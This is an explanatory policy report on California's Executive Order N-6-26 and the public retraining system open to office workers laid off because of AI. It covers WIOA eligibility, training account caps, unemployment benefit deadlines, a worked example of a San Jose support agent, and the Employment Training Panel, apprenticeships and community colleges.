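# Retraining for office workers displaced by AI under California's Executive Order N-6-26

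## How a laid-off worker gets public retraining in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26 on May 21, 2026, directing California's agencies to prepare for job losses from artificial intelligence. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) lists work on severance, layoff data, worker ownership and job training, including an "AI playbook" for connecting laid-off workers with courses. Agencies must research and propose policies, according to *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight on AI's Impact* (2026), by the law firm Weintraub Tobin. Employers face no immediate requirements, according to *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order To Confront Economic Impacts of AI* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law.

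For someone who has just lost an office job, the order matters mainly through its changes to California's existing public training system. That system pays for retraining, which prepares a worker for a different occupation, and for upskilling, which improves a worker's skills in their current one.

### The money and the agencies

Most of the money for public retraining is federal. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which Congress passed in 2014, funds most public job centers and much of the retraining that laid-off workers get. It has separate programs for adults, youth and dislocated workers. The law uses "dislocated workers" for people who have lost a job through a layoff or closure and meet certain conditions.

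The US Department of Labor sends California's share to the Employment Development Department (EDD), the state department that also pays unemployment insurance. EDD must pass 60 percent of the dislocated worker money and 85 percent of the adult money to 45 local areas, under a formula in the statute. EDD's *Report on the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Program Funding Availability* lists these percentages for the program year that began in July 2023. The state keeps the rest for statewide projects and for its work with employers that are laying people off.

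Each local area has a workforce development board, or local board, which oversees the job centers there. State law requires a local board to spend the equivalent of 30 percent of its adult and dislocated worker allocation on training, and a board that falls short must submit a corrective plan to EDD. Up to 10 percentage points can come from outside sources, such as federal Pell Grants for low-income students, so a board can comply by spending only 20 percent of its own allocation on training. Much of the rest pays for running the job centers, career advice, and help with résumés and job searches.

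The Labor and Workforce Development Agency (the Labor Agency) oversees EDD and the state's other labor and training departments. It also oversees the California Workforce Development Board, which leads the writing of the state's workforce plan and assesses training programs. A laid-off worker will probably never deal with the board. EDD distributes the money, writes eligibility guidance and negotiates performance targets with the local areas.

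A laid-off worker gets access to public retraining through a job center, officially called an America's Job Center of California. The state has 175 of these centers, including smaller affiliate sites, according to *2025 State of the Workforce* (2025), a set of profiles by the National Association of State Workforce Agencies.

### Who counts as a dislocated worker

The definition is federal, and Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) reproduces the statute. EDD's *WIOA Title I Eligibility Technical Assistance Guide* (2024) turns it into a checklist for job center staff. Under the general category a person must meet all three of these conditions:

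1. The employer has terminated or laid off the person, or has given notice of it.
2. The person qualifies for unemployment benefits or has used them up. Someone who does not qualify, because of low earnings or an employer outside the unemployment insurance system, can instead show a long enough work history.
3. The person is unlikely to return to the previous industry or occupation.

Workers who lose a job in a permanent closure or a "substantial layoff" also qualify, without having to show that they are unlikely to find work in their old occupation again. Self-employed people can qualify if they are out of work because of general economic conditions where they live or a natural disaster. The last two categories cover certain homemakers who have lost the family income they depended on, and spouses of service members.

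The third condition of the general category matters most for someone who lost work to AI. Federal law does not define it, and local boards can write their own definition. EDD suggests several kinds of evidence: an official list of declining occupations, rejection letters, few openings in CalJOBS (the state's online job system), or a skills assessment. EDD does not list AI, but a board can still treat an occupation that AI is shrinking as a declining one.

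Everyone must also be at least 18 and have permission to work in the United States before starting occupational training. Men in the relevant age groups must have registered for Selective Service. Meeting the eligibility requirements does not give a worker the right to a course. EDD states that WIOA is not an entitlement and that local boards have to serve eligible people only while funds last.

### Layoff notices, employer visits and training accounts

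The process starts before a large layoff, when the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to give 60 days' notice to the workers and to state and local officials. Despite its name, the act provides no retraining. California's own version covers workplaces with 75 or more employees. According to EDD's summary, it applies to a closure of any size, a layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days, and a move of at least 100 miles.

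Employers filed 1,506 of these notices in California between July 2024 and June 2025, affecting 93,273 employees, according to the California Workforce Development Board's *Results Achieved Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA)*, the state's annual report to the federal government. That total does not include layoffs at a company that lets ten people go each quarter.

A layoff notice should bring a visit from the local board's Rapid Response team, which plans with the employer and offers workers orientations, job fairs and workshops on job search and résumés. Rapid Response money can also go toward preventing layoffs. The California Workforce Association's *Beyond the WARN Notice*, a toolkit for local boards, reports that boards left 24 percent of the money, or $4.8 million, unspent in 2024–25, and attributes this to boards not knowing what they can fund.

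The toolkit's main success story is Ventura County, where the board used financial stress scores to find struggling employers early and reported 201 jobs saved. That count depends on the board's own judgment of which jobs were at risk. The scores could also miss layoffs caused by AI, because a company that replaces its support desk with a chatbot may be in excellent financial health.

For the course itself, the usual instrument is an individual training account. The worker does not receive cash. The local board pays a training provider on the worker's behalf, up to a cap that it sets locally:

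- The City of Oakland allows $6,000, with more possible case by case for occupations in very high demand.
- In Long Beach the maximum is $7,500, under the City of Long Beach's *Individual Training Accounts (ITA)*.
- The San Luis Obispo Workforce Development Board allows $8,000, which has to cover supplies from the provider as well as tuition.

So $6,000 to $8,000 is a fair working range. The money can go only to a provider on the state's Eligible Training Provider List. EDD maintains that list, with cost and performance data for each program, according to San Joaquin County WorkNet's local policy. The course must also match demand for workers. San Francisco's workforce office, OEWD, ties its accounts to occupations in demand locally, in the wider region or wherever the trainee is willing to move, and it can also approve courses for sectors with strong growth prospects.

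### A customer support agent in San Jose

Suppose a software company in San Jose with several hundred employees moves most of its customer support to an AI system and lays off 60 agents. One of them earned $28 an hour.

Sixty layoffs in one month is over the WARN threshold, so she gets 60 days' notice. If her employer keeps her on through that period, she has about two months of pay left. She already counts as a dislocated worker, because EDD treats the threshold as a reasonable test of a substantial layoff. She can also start a course before her last day. San Bernardino County's *WIOA Training Services* (2024) allows training funds for dislocated workers "as soon as they have layoff notices", and the federal definition behind that rule also applies in San Jose.

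**The job center.** San Jose's program is work2future, which lists centers at the Kirk Community Center and at an EDD office on Zanker Road. She applies there or through CalJOBS, with her layoff letter and proof of age and work authorization. She can first be delayed here, because EDD has found no federal limit on how long verification can take and leaves time limits to local boards. CalJOBS automatically closes an application after 90 days without further action.

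In the assessment, a staff member interviews the worker to find out whether she needs training to earn close to her old wage, and whether she has the skills to finish the course she wants. She does not have to spend a set number of weeks looking for a job first. EDD forbids local boards from taking a "work first" approach, in which any job counts as a good outcome. But the staff member has to document the need for training in the worker's file, and the board has to have money left.

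She picks a pharmacy technician program. Health is a sensible direction because education and health services added 156,600 jobs in California in the year to April 2025, more than any other sector, according to NASWA's profile. Both the provider and the program have to be on the state list. Community colleges are one source of such courses. Under the City of San Jose's *work2future Training Agreement* (2021), for example, the Gavilan community college district agreed to teach clients who wanted to change careers or upgrade their skills.

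The board pays for training with WIOA money only after the worker shows that other grants, such as a Pell Grant, are unavailable or not enough. In Oakland, where the cap is $6,000, her training account would cover all of a $5,500 program. She then waits for the next class to begin, which at a college may not be until the next term.

WIOA pays for the course but not the worker's living costs, so once her wages stop she depends on unemployment insurance. California has held the maximum weekly benefit at $450 since 2005, and a regular claim lasts up to 26 weeks. At her old wage, she would qualify for the maximum, about 40 percent of what she earned.

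She can keep those benefits while she studies. If EDD approves her for the California Training Benefits program, she does not have to look for work, be available for it or accept an offer while in training, according to EDD's *California Training Benefits*. Without approval, she can still collect benefits during the course, but she must keep looking for work and accept suitable work, even in the middle of a term.

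Going through the job center helps a worker qualify for California Training Benefits because WIOA training is one of the approved types. According to EDD's *Eligible Training Types for California Training Benefits*, the worker's training representative sends EDD a form confirming the enrollment, and the worker reports the start of the course during the first week of class. EDD may still ask for an interview or more paperwork before it decides.

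The most important deadline is the one for a training extension, which adds weeks of benefits at the same rate. Without the extension, a laid-off worker can't afford a course that outlasts her claim. To qualify, she must contact EDD before the sixteenth week of benefit payments and start training before the claim expires, according to EDD's *Training Extension*. In late 2024, Californians stayed on benefits for an average of 18.1 weeks, and 52.7 percent used up their benefits without finding a new job, according to NASWA. The deadline to contact EDD is easy to miss because it comes while many people are still applying for the kind of job they lost.

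If the company had laid off 12 agents instead of 60, there would be no WARN notice, and she would probably have to show that she was unlikely to return to customer support. The easiest proof would be a mandatory reemployment appointment from EDD, which California accepts as sufficient evidence on its own. After the first benefit payment, an automated system selects claimants for these appointments if they seem likely to exhaust their benefits. Because the appointment comes after the job has ended, an agent who waits for the appointment letter starts the process weeks later than one who takes her notice to a job center.

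### Where the path fits office workers badly

Public retraining is designed for employees with an employer, a layoff date and an unemployment claim. A freelance copywriter whose clients have switched to AI has none of these. Ending a freelancer's contract does not trigger a WARN notice. To count as dislocated, the copywriter has to trace the lost income to general economic conditions in the community, an awkward fit when the cause is clients switching to AI. EDD does let local boards include self-employment for which local demand is low or falling. Even then, a freelancer with no valid unemployment claim cannot use California Training Benefits, so the board might pay for the course but the copywriter would have no unemployment benefits to live on while taking it.

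Long severance can delay a worker's contact with the retraining system. Savings and severance don't affect eligibility as a dislocated worker, so a programmer with six months' severance is as eligible as anyone else. But many of the system's prompts, such as the reemployment appointment, the training benefits and the extension, depend on an unemployment claim. If the programmer files only when the severance runs out, they will hear from EDD half a year after the layoff.

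Training can also cost more than public funding covers. A $12,000 programming or data course costs twice Oakland's $6,000 cap. Under an older policy, San Francisco's OEWD made trainees responsible for everything above $6,000. For the San Jose agent, the remaining $6,000 would equal more than 13 weeks of unemployment benefits. San Francisco also uses city money to fund additional training accounts, but people in poorer areas can't count on similar local funding.

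A worker who finds and pays for their own course can still apply for California Training Benefits, under stricter conditions. The course must be full time, normally at least 20 hours a week, so a few evenings of online lessons in using AI tools would fall far short. It must also be at an accredited school and take no more than 24 months to complete. EDD also checks whether California has too few jobs for the worker's current skills and a growing need for the new ones. EDD accepts "advancements in technology" as a reason why someone is unlikely to return to their last job, which suits people displaced by AI particularly well.

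The program also leads mostly to modest wages, which is a problem for better-paid office workers. The median dislocated worker in the state's latest annual report earned $10,850 in the second quarter after leaving the program, or roughly $43,000 a year. A full-time worker earning California's average hourly pay, $40.24 according to NASWA, makes about $84,000 a year. For the support agent, who earned about $58,000, the typical result is a pay cut, and for a programmer the cut would be much larger.

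### How many people it reaches

The annual report's performance tables for July 2024 to June 2025 give rates and medians for dislocated workers, but not how many were served or trained. EDD's *Workforce Services Information Notice* (January 2026) shows the same results in its summary table and attaches the participant data.

| Dislocated workers, California | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in the second quarter after leaving | 70.6% | 71.0% |
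| Employed in the fourth quarter after leaving | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| Median earnings, second quarter after leaving | $10,850 | $9,500 |
| Earned a credential | 78.0% | 71.5% |

The board says the employment rates cover people who left the program in 2022 and the first half of 2023, which was before most of the layoffs that prompted the order. The rates also combine people who took a course with people who only had help with job search. The table has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 70.6 percent would have found work without the program.

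The Los Angeles County Department of Economic Opportunity served 1,885 dislocated workers in 2023–24, compared with 9,677 people in the adult program. Not all of the 1,885 will have received training. That is few for a county of about ten million people, even allowing for the other local boards that serve parts of it.

The adult program runs through the same job centers and uses the same kind of training account. Nationwide, 249,183 adults received career services through the program in 2024–25 and 109,506 received training, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report*. Training cost an average of $2,469 per person, less than half of what Oakland allows. The rate of training-related employment was 37.4 percent.

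## What the order says about retraining

Governor Newsom's signing of the order changed nothing for workers at California's job centers, who still face the same eligibility rules and caps on training accounts. *Executive Order N-6-26* opens with several pages of background and then gives instructions in 14 numbered sections. Sections 3(d), 5, 11 and 12 contain nearly everything about training.

The word "retraining" appears once in the order, in the full name of the WARN Act. In the instructions, Newsom uses the terms "training", "upskilling" and "dislocated worker strategies", so agencies can comply through either retraining or upskilling.

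| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3(d) | Labor Agency, with the Jobs First Council | Recommend better ways to connect unemployed workers with training and upskilling | November 17, 2026 (180 days) | Governor |
| 5 | Labor Agency | Review existing training programs | October 15, 2026 | None named |
| 5 | EDD, with local boards | Write the AI playbook | None | None named |
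| 5 | EDD | Advise on using WIOA resources for AI literacy programs | None | Local boards |
| 11 | Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz) | Help businesses adopt AI while supporting training, and work with the Employment Training Panel | None | None named |
| 12 | Colleges and universities | Consider expanding workforce preparation and on-the-job training | None (a request) | None named |

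### The review and the AI playbook

Section 5, which is two sentences long, matters most to a laid-off office worker. In the first sentence, Newsom tells the Labor Agency to review existing training programs so that they are "fit for purpose" and aimed at growing industries and professions. The agency has to consult a wide range of groups, including businesses, unions, community colleges and the Jobs First Council, a state body that works on regional economic development.

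The order does not define "fit for purpose" or name a measure for it, such as what trainees earn a year later or how many find work in the occupation they trained for. It also does not list the programs to review or require a written report. Section 3(d) requires the Labor Agency to submit recommendations to the governor, but on a literal reading of section 5, the agency could finish the review without publishing anything.

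The order's emphasis on growing industries overlaps with an existing WIOA rule that local boards match training accounts to demand for workers. Under that rule, a pharmacy technician course qualifies today and a course in a shrinking trade should not. The review could change more in programs outside WIOA. The order also gives no time frame for "growing". That is a problem for a review prompted by AI, because an occupation can be adding jobs when a trainee enrolls and cutting them by the time she graduates.

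The second sentence requires EDD to write an AI playbook with the local boards, a guide to "expand dislocated worker strategies for occupations exposed to AI". The October 15 deadline appears only in the sentence about the review, so the more natural reading is that the playbook has no deadline, though someone could read the date as covering the whole section. Newsom did set dates for other EDD work. The department had 90 days to launch a dashboard on AI and employment, and twice a year through the end of 2027 it must summarize what businesses report about technology and hiring.

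Local boards can currently write their own test of whether a worker is unlikely to return to the old occupation. EDD could use the playbook, a guide for job center staff, to tell boards which occupations AI is shrinking and what evidence to accept. This would help the support agent whose employer lays off 12 people instead of 60, because she would no longer have to build her case from rejection letters. EDD could do this without a new law, but it could not use the playbook to make training an entitlement or to create a new federal category of eligible worker.

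The last part of section 5 requires EDD to advise local boards on using WIOA resources for "AI literacy-related programs", the only subject of study that the section names. An AI literacy course is a short general course in using AI tools and does not prepare anyone for a particular occupation. It could help a marketing employee whose job now involves those tools, but a support agent whose whole department was eliminated would still need to train for another occupation.

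California was already promoting such courses. In the order's background pages, Newsom cites agreements with Nvidia, Adobe, Google, IBM and Microsoft to expand AI literacy training with California State University and the community colleges. Section 5 adds a second way to promote the courses, through the local boards and their federal money.

### Unemployed workers, small businesses and colleges

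Section 3(d) covers more people than the playbook does. It requires the Labor Agency to recommend how to connect "unemployed workers" with training, a group that is broader than the legal category of dislocated workers and includes freelancers such as the copywriter who lost clients to AI. The recommendations could therefore cover people whom WIOA serves badly, including through Workforce Pell, a federal grant program named in the order.

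The agency's task is only to recommend options for connecting people with training. Someone else would have to adopt and pay for them. Still, the present system is weak at making these connections. Telling every claimant in the first week about the deadline for a training extension, for example, would cost little.

Section 11 requires GO-Biz, the state's business development office, to encourage businesses to adopt "opportunity AI", a term the order does not define. This work includes teaching small businesses to use AI "while supporting workforce training and retention" and "engagement" with the Employment Training Panel, the state body that reimburses employers for training workers. The order does not instruct the panel to approve more training or favor any occupation.

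This is mostly upskilling for people who still have jobs. It could prevent some layoffs, if a small firm teaches its bookkeeper to use an AI system instead of replacing her with one. It could also speed up the displacement the rest of the order addresses, because a firm that learns to automate its customer email may need fewer people to answer it. Newsom asks for worker retention alongside AI adoption but attaches no condition requiring it.

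In section 12, Newsom requests action from institutions of higher education ("are requested to"), whereas he orders agencies to act ("shall"). He asks the institutions to evaluate their existing efforts to prepare a workforce for new technologies and to expand those efforts "where appropriate". He also asks them to consider adding on-the-job training to their academic programs, including apprenticeships and training that leads to jobs for recent graduates. Because that part focuses on recent graduates, it offers little to a 45-year-old programmer who already has a degree.

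Under section 14, agencies must also use the findings of Engaged California, the state's online public consultation on AI, in all of this work "to the extent practicable".

### How the order became a plan for four occupations

Section 5 of the order refers only to "occupations exposed to AI", with no definition, list or index to show which occupations qualify. Many accounts describe the order as a training plan for people in customer service, software development, marketing and sales, but the signed text mentions none of those occupations and doesn't use the term "white-collar".

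The background pages do not narrow down what counts as exposed. They mention AI in transportation, retail, manufacturing, energy, education, healthcare, and IT and telecom, which together employ people in almost every kind of job. In practice, EDD and the local boards will decide when they write the playbook.

The press release from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom has no occupation list either, but it describes the training tasks more generously than the order does. It lists "expanded workforce training" among the policies the state will explore. It presents the playbook as a way to "modernize job training programs" and update target industries. This combines EDD's guide with the Labor Agency's separate review. The release also says the state will connect dislocated workers with "training and technical assistance", but section 5 of the order directs the technical assistance to local boards.

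The press release also differs from the order in two larger ways. It lists "more on-the-job training and AI preparation in higher education" among the things the order directs state agencies to add, but section 12 only requests that colleges evaluate the idea. The release describes the state's volunteer programs as a source of "essential training for entry-level workers", while section 3(c) refers to service opportunities that provide work experience.

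The four occupations seem to come from The New York Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom to Sign Executive Order Aimed at A.I. Job Loss*. According to the newspaper, the order calls for an expansion of job training, "particularly for white-collar workers" such as customer service representatives, software developers, and marketing and sales people. The article opens by describing an order "to explore a broad overhaul of labor policies", which is much closer to the order's text.

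The reporters may have got the list from Newsom or his staff. They evidently had more than the signed order, because they also describe an examination of "universal basic capital", under which all residents would own stakes in assets such as stocks. That phrase is in the press release but not the order. So the list may well reflect what the administration had in mind, but it does not bind EDD.

Other outlets then repeated the claim and made it more specific. SFist, a San Francisco news site, cites the Times for the four occupations. SiliconANGLE (2026) changed "job training" to the narrower "expanded retraining programs" and said Newsom wanted them. The Decoder's *California governor signs first US executive order to protect workers* shortened the claim to "expanded retraining programs focused on office workers". A reader who saw only that version would expect new courses for office staff.

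News reports also differed on how far along the policy was. CalMatters wrote in one version of *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026) that the order "calls for increased job training", and in another that it calls for "the study of" increased job training. The second description is better. The Miami Herald reported that the Labor Agency would have to draft regulations on support for laid-off workers, but Section 3 requires reviews, recommendations and a workplan, not regulations.

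The four occupations are only a guess at what EDD might choose, and there are other candidates. Axios' *How California is preparing for AI workforce disruption* (2026) lists software development, manufacturing, health care, customer service and certain administrative roles. Only software and customer service are also among the four. EDD's choice matters for which fields people retrain for as well as whom the state helps. If EDD treated all of health care as exposed, the support agent's pharmacy technician course would start to look like a move from one exposed occupation to another.

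### What the order expands

Newsom's order does not provide more money for training, make more people eligible or enlarge training accounts. Its numbered sections contain no dollar figures, and new state spending would need the Legislature's approval. The dollar figures in the background pages describe the size of the AI industry, past programs and benefits. One is the nearly $1.6 billion in investments that Newsom credits to the Jobs First initiative in 2025, which he says helped train more than 142,000 workers.

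The order says EDD must "expand" its "strategies" for dislocated workers, and colleges may expand what they already do. This expansion consists of more planning for agencies and encouragement for local boards to consider another use for their federal money. More people might also hear about training if the Labor Agency makes good recommendations and they are carried out.

Without new money, carrying out the AI literacy clause would leave less for retraining people for new occupations. Suppose a local board has $600,000 for training accounts and pays $6,000 per person, the cap in Oakland, so it can retrain 100 people. If it moves $60,000 into AI literacy courses at $200 each, it can retrain 90 people and give 300 others a short course. Total enrollment would rise from 100 to 390, although ten fewer people would prepare for a new occupation. Anyone judging the order by enrollment would need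 to know which kind of course people took.

Section 5 does not require EDD to find out whether AI literacy courses help anyone get a job before advising boards on paying for them. There is still a case for the cheap courses, because some laid-off workers need only a modest update to get hired again in the same line of work, and a $200 course is an inexpensive way to find out who they are. Boards might also find idle money for them, such as their unspent Rapid Response funds.

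The order also creates no rights or benefits "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state, according to its closing paragraph. A worker therefore cannot sue EDD over a late playbook, or demand a place in a course because her occupation is exposed to AI. The agencies answer to the governor, so pressure to finish the work has to come from his office. Newsom leaves office in January 2027 because of term limits, according to the Associated Press report *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), carried by ABC News. His successor can drop whatever the agencies recommend.

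Employment lawyers read the order as a guide to future policy. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Executive Order N-6-26*, describes reviews, reports and tools that will inform later legislation, and warns employers not to dismiss them as a distant debate. The Daily Journal's *Newsom AI order puts employers on notice* (2026) anticipates possible changes to layoff notices, severance rules and bargaining over job losses, all of which could cost employers money. Laid-off workers have more reason to watch the state budget, because any money for extra courses would have to appear there.

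### Preparing for job losses or preventing them

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the order but called it insufficient. "Catastrophic job loss from AI is not inevitable, it's a political choice," she told CalMatters, adding that the state had to act now as well as study the problem. Her objection applies especially to retraining, because a training account helps a worker only after the employer has decided to cut the job. If laws or union contracts can influence that decision, a policy that begins at the layoff comes too late to prevent the job loss.

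Unions had some leverage over Newsom because labor leaders had threatened in February 2026 to withhold support from a 2028 presidential campaign if he did not protect workers from AI. He signed the order one day after Meta laid off 8,000 people and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited AI in a memo to staff.

The administration expects AI to disrupt work and says California must prepare. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom writes of the disruption that AI "will bring to the workforce", and Newsom argues that the state must "reimagine the entire system". The order is more cautious and refers to "potential disruptions". Newsom also considers unemployment insurance inadequate for what AI companies are predicting, according to SFist's summary of the Times report. Another, practical argument for starting early is that courses take months and program changes can take longer, so a state that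 waits for clear evidence of mass layoffs will have little to offer the first people who lose their jobs.

Michael Bernick, an employment lawyer who used to run EDD, told Axios in June 2026 that "we just don't know" what AI is doing to jobs yet, and that labor market data had not shown widespread losses directly attributable to it. He thinks studying the question is the right approach for now. Drew Spence, who manages policy programs at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, also wants more data, and distinguishes between employers who replace workers with AI and those who use it to make workers more productive. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, sees a role for government in easing the transition even though "the jury is still out" on whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, according to ABC7 News' *CA eyes AI regulation as Newsom orders new workforce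 protections* (2026).

The order's timetable partly follows Bernick's advice. The review of academic research and the unemployment dashboard were due on August 19, eight weeks before the training review and three months before the recommendations on connecting people with courses. In principle, the Labor Agency would know more about which jobs were disappearing before it proposed anything, but eight weeks is a short time to rethink the state's training programs based on new data.

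Uncertainty about AI justifies delaying some training decisions more than others. A state needs good evidence that programming jobs are disappearing before it steers thousands of people away from programming. But a laid-off support agent needs help whatever caused the layoff, and WIOA already covers her either way. California could put more money into training accounts for laid-off workers while economists still disagree about AI's total effect on employment. Whether that money would be well spent depends on how much the courses raise earnings, which is a separate question from how many jobs AI eliminates.

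The order includes one existing tool for preventing layoffs. It requires the Labor Agency to plan how to enroll more employers in Work Sharing, a program that gives businesses an alternative to cutting staff. Most of the other preventive measures came from the Legislature. On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed laws that stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, add AI information to layoff notices, restrict surveillance of emotions, neural data and workplace bathrooms, and keep clinical decisions with licensed professionals, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) and the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). He vetoed two bills that would have protected health care workers, Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Two health bills were still undecided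 in an earlier version of the article, Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Those bills would have banned replacing mental health workers with AI and protected staff who refuse to follow AI recommendations.

The firing law, SB 947, takes effect in July 2027 (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). It covers cases where software decides whom to fire or discipline, so it would not have saved the San Jose agent's job, because her employer's managers made the decision to replace a department with software. AB 1609, which Newsom signed earlier in September, is more likely to preserve some jobs like hers. It requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions. A company could comply with far fewer agents than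 it used to employ.

The layoff notice law, SB 951, has the most direct connection to retraining. Xinhua reports that when AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes the displacement, the employer must add information about it to the notice that state law already requires. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The added information could help a local board's Rapid Response team identify an AI-exposed occupation before the workers' last day and suggest suitable courses at the first meeting. The law applies only where a notice was already due, so an employer that lays off 12 agents would still not have to notify the board.

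## The state's other training programs and their budgets

Employers, unions, colleges and the federal student aid system run or pay for much of California's public training outside the job centers. Most of these programs do not require trainees to qualify as dislocated workers, but few are aimed at people leaving marketing or programming.

| Program | Who runs it | Who pays | Whom it mainly admits |
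|---|---|---|---|
| Employment Training Panel | A state panel of eight members | Employers, through a tax | Employees of companies that apply |
| High Road Training Partnerships | California Workforce Development Board | The state, through grants | People who face barriers to employment |
| Registered apprenticeships | Division of Apprenticeship Standards, with employers and unions | Employers pay wages; the state helps with training costs | People whom an employer takes on as apprentices |
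| Community colleges | Local college districts | Mostly the state and local property taxes | Any adult |
| University extension | University campuses | Mostly students, through fees | Any adult who can pay |
| Workforce Pell | US Department of Education, with state approval of courses | The federal government | Lower-income students in approved short courses |

### Training through employers

The Employment Training Panel has its own tax, which California employers pay alongside their unemployment insurance tax. The panel gets nothing from the General Fund, the state's main pot of tax revenue, according to its *Program Overview*. The tax brought in $121 million in 2024–25, according to the panel's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2026). A state budget deficit therefore hurts the panel less than it hurts programs that rely on grants.

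A company signs a contract with the panel, arranges the courses and usually keeps paying wages during the training. Before the panel reimburses it, the company must prove that the employees completed their hours and stayed in their jobs, usually full time for 90 days, at or above a set wage. If an employee quits on day 60, the company normally can't claim for her.

Paying for training only after trainees have kept a job for 90 days keeps public money from going to courses that nobody finishes. It also favors people who already have jobs, because an employer can be fairly sure that most of its own staff will still be there in 90 days. A school that trains unemployed people has to recruit them, teach them, find them an employer and then wait 90 days to learn whether it will be paid.

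The results are lopsided. Of the 53,402 people who met all the requirements under contracts completed in 2024–25 and funded by the employer tax, only 335 were "new hires", the panel's category for people who start without a job. That is about one in 160. The contractors earned an average of about $4,990 for each new hire and $1,207 for each existing employee. (The panel calls existing employees "retrainees", although most of what they get is upskilling in the sense used here.)

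The Legislature created the panel in 1982 to quickly move the many people who had lost their jobs in plant closures into new ones. Its purpose later widened to include helping California businesses compete, and the program now serves very few unemployed people.

A laid-off marketer or programmer can't apply directly to the Employment Training Panel. Its *Eligibility FAQs* explain that it contracts only with employers and groups of employers, and refer individuals elsewhere. Laid-off workers can get training only through a contract covering several employers, which a community college, local board or training school can hold. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Employment Training Panel Toolkit* confirms that the funding can cover people who are "unemployed at the start of training". Under the standard test, which the Employment Training Panel (2018) summarized in its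 rules for veterans, a trainee needs either 90 days of continuous employment before the course or eligibility for unemployment benefits. A laid-off programmer with an unemployment claim would meet this test, but a freelance copywriter probably wouldn't.

Someone who still has an office job has a better chance of getting training, if the employer applies. The panel's priority industries include information, finance and professional services, and priority status can bring a higher reimbursement rate. Few such companies have used the program so far. In 2024–25, information companies had 385 trainees and professional, scientific and technical firms had 2,838, together about 6 percent of the total, compared with 44 percent for manufacturing.

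The Employment Training Panel is large enough to retrain many displaced office workers. Staff told the panel at its May meeting that 58,681 people had completed training since July 2025, and that the year's new contracts should cover about 73,000 more (Employment Training Panel, 2026). The panel's *Funding Priorities & Limitations* sets aside $114.3 million for 2026–27, a quarter of it for contracts covering several employers. Spending that entire quarter, $28.6 million, on unemployed people at $4,990 each would train about 5,700 of them. Nobody has proposed this, and employers who pay the tax that funds the panel would object, but it would be a much larger change than anything in the order.

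### High Road partnerships and apprenticeships

Public training courses often lead to low-paid jobs that people soon leave, a problem Newsom tried to fix with High Road Training Partnerships. The California Workforce Development Board gives grants to projects in which employers help shape the training and have a stake in what happens to workers afterwards. In April 2026 the board awarded $18.6 million to train at least 4,600 people, according to the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom expands apprenticeships and workforce training for more than 60,000 Californians*. That is about $4,000 per person. The partnerships had trained 32,000 people since 2019, most of whom faced barriers to employment.

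The grants have had mixed results. *Newsom Promised to Help Californians Build New Careers*, Echelman's June 2026 CalMatters article, describes a health care training center founded in Oakland that used the grants to help more than 5,500 workers find better jobs. Another grant was meant to train workers for Proterra, an electric vehicle company, which closed before they could start. Partnering with an employer makes a job at the end more likely, but it also makes the course depend on how well that employer does.

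Laid-off office workers could use a High Road project only if one nearby offered suitable training and had places for them. Of the three projects that the governor's office highlighted in April, one trains unemployed young people for health care and another trains community mental health workers. The third, run by the San Bernardino community college district, covers several industries, including cybersecurity, and might help a programmer who lives there.

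Unlike training accounts, apprenticeships provide wages while workers learn an occupation, so apprentices do not have to live on unemployment benefits during training. The governor's office puts median wages in the building trades above $70,000 a year, while the median dislocated worker earns roughly $43,000 a year after leaving a WIOA program.

Most of the state's apprenticeship support goes to construction. The Division of Apprenticeship Standards, part of the Department of Industrial Relations, oversees registered apprenticeships. In April it granted $18.6 million to 160 programs with more than 55,000 apprentices, all in the building and construction trades. The Employment Training Panel also pays for apprenticeships, and in September 2026 it approved 64 projects worth over $28 million. Sixty-three of them were in construction (Employment Training Panel, *What's New*, 2026).

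The state has tried to widen the range of apprenticeships by putting $95 million over two years into an Apprenticeship Innovation Fund for fields such as technology, advanced manufacturing and health care. More than 29,000 registered apprentices had trained through the fund by January 2026, according to the State of California's *Labor and Workforce Development*, a chapter of the governor's January budget proposal. The chapter does not break this number down by occupation, so it could include many hospital workers and few programmers. Apprenticeships also require employers to hire the apprentices, and a software company that is replacing junior programmers with AI has little reason to do so.

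Newsom set a goal of 500,000 apprentices by 2029, and his office now says the state has passed it, with 674,735 "earn-and-learn opportunities". Only 245,342 of those are registered apprenticeships. The smaller number is the relevant one for an office worker who wants a paid route into a recognized occupation, and it includes everyone who has started since Newsom took office in 2019.

### Colleges and extension courses

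Community colleges are the most realistic option for many office workers. They admit adults regardless of why they lost their jobs, and they teach subjects from bookkeeping to nursing. However, popular programs may have waiting lists, and students will need money to live on while they study.

The colleges also did better than the labor agencies in the enacted 2026–27 budget, which includes $16.3 billion for them from all sources, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Summary*. Money for growth should let enrollment rise by a combined 2.5 percent in 2026–27. Three smaller items bear more directly on people changing careers:

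- $37 million, of which $2 million is ongoing, helps colleges award credit for what students already know from work.
- The Strong Workforce Program, which supports job-related courses, gets $15.8 million for one year.
- A project for low-income adult workers who want steadier, better-paid jobs gets $9.7 million over three years.

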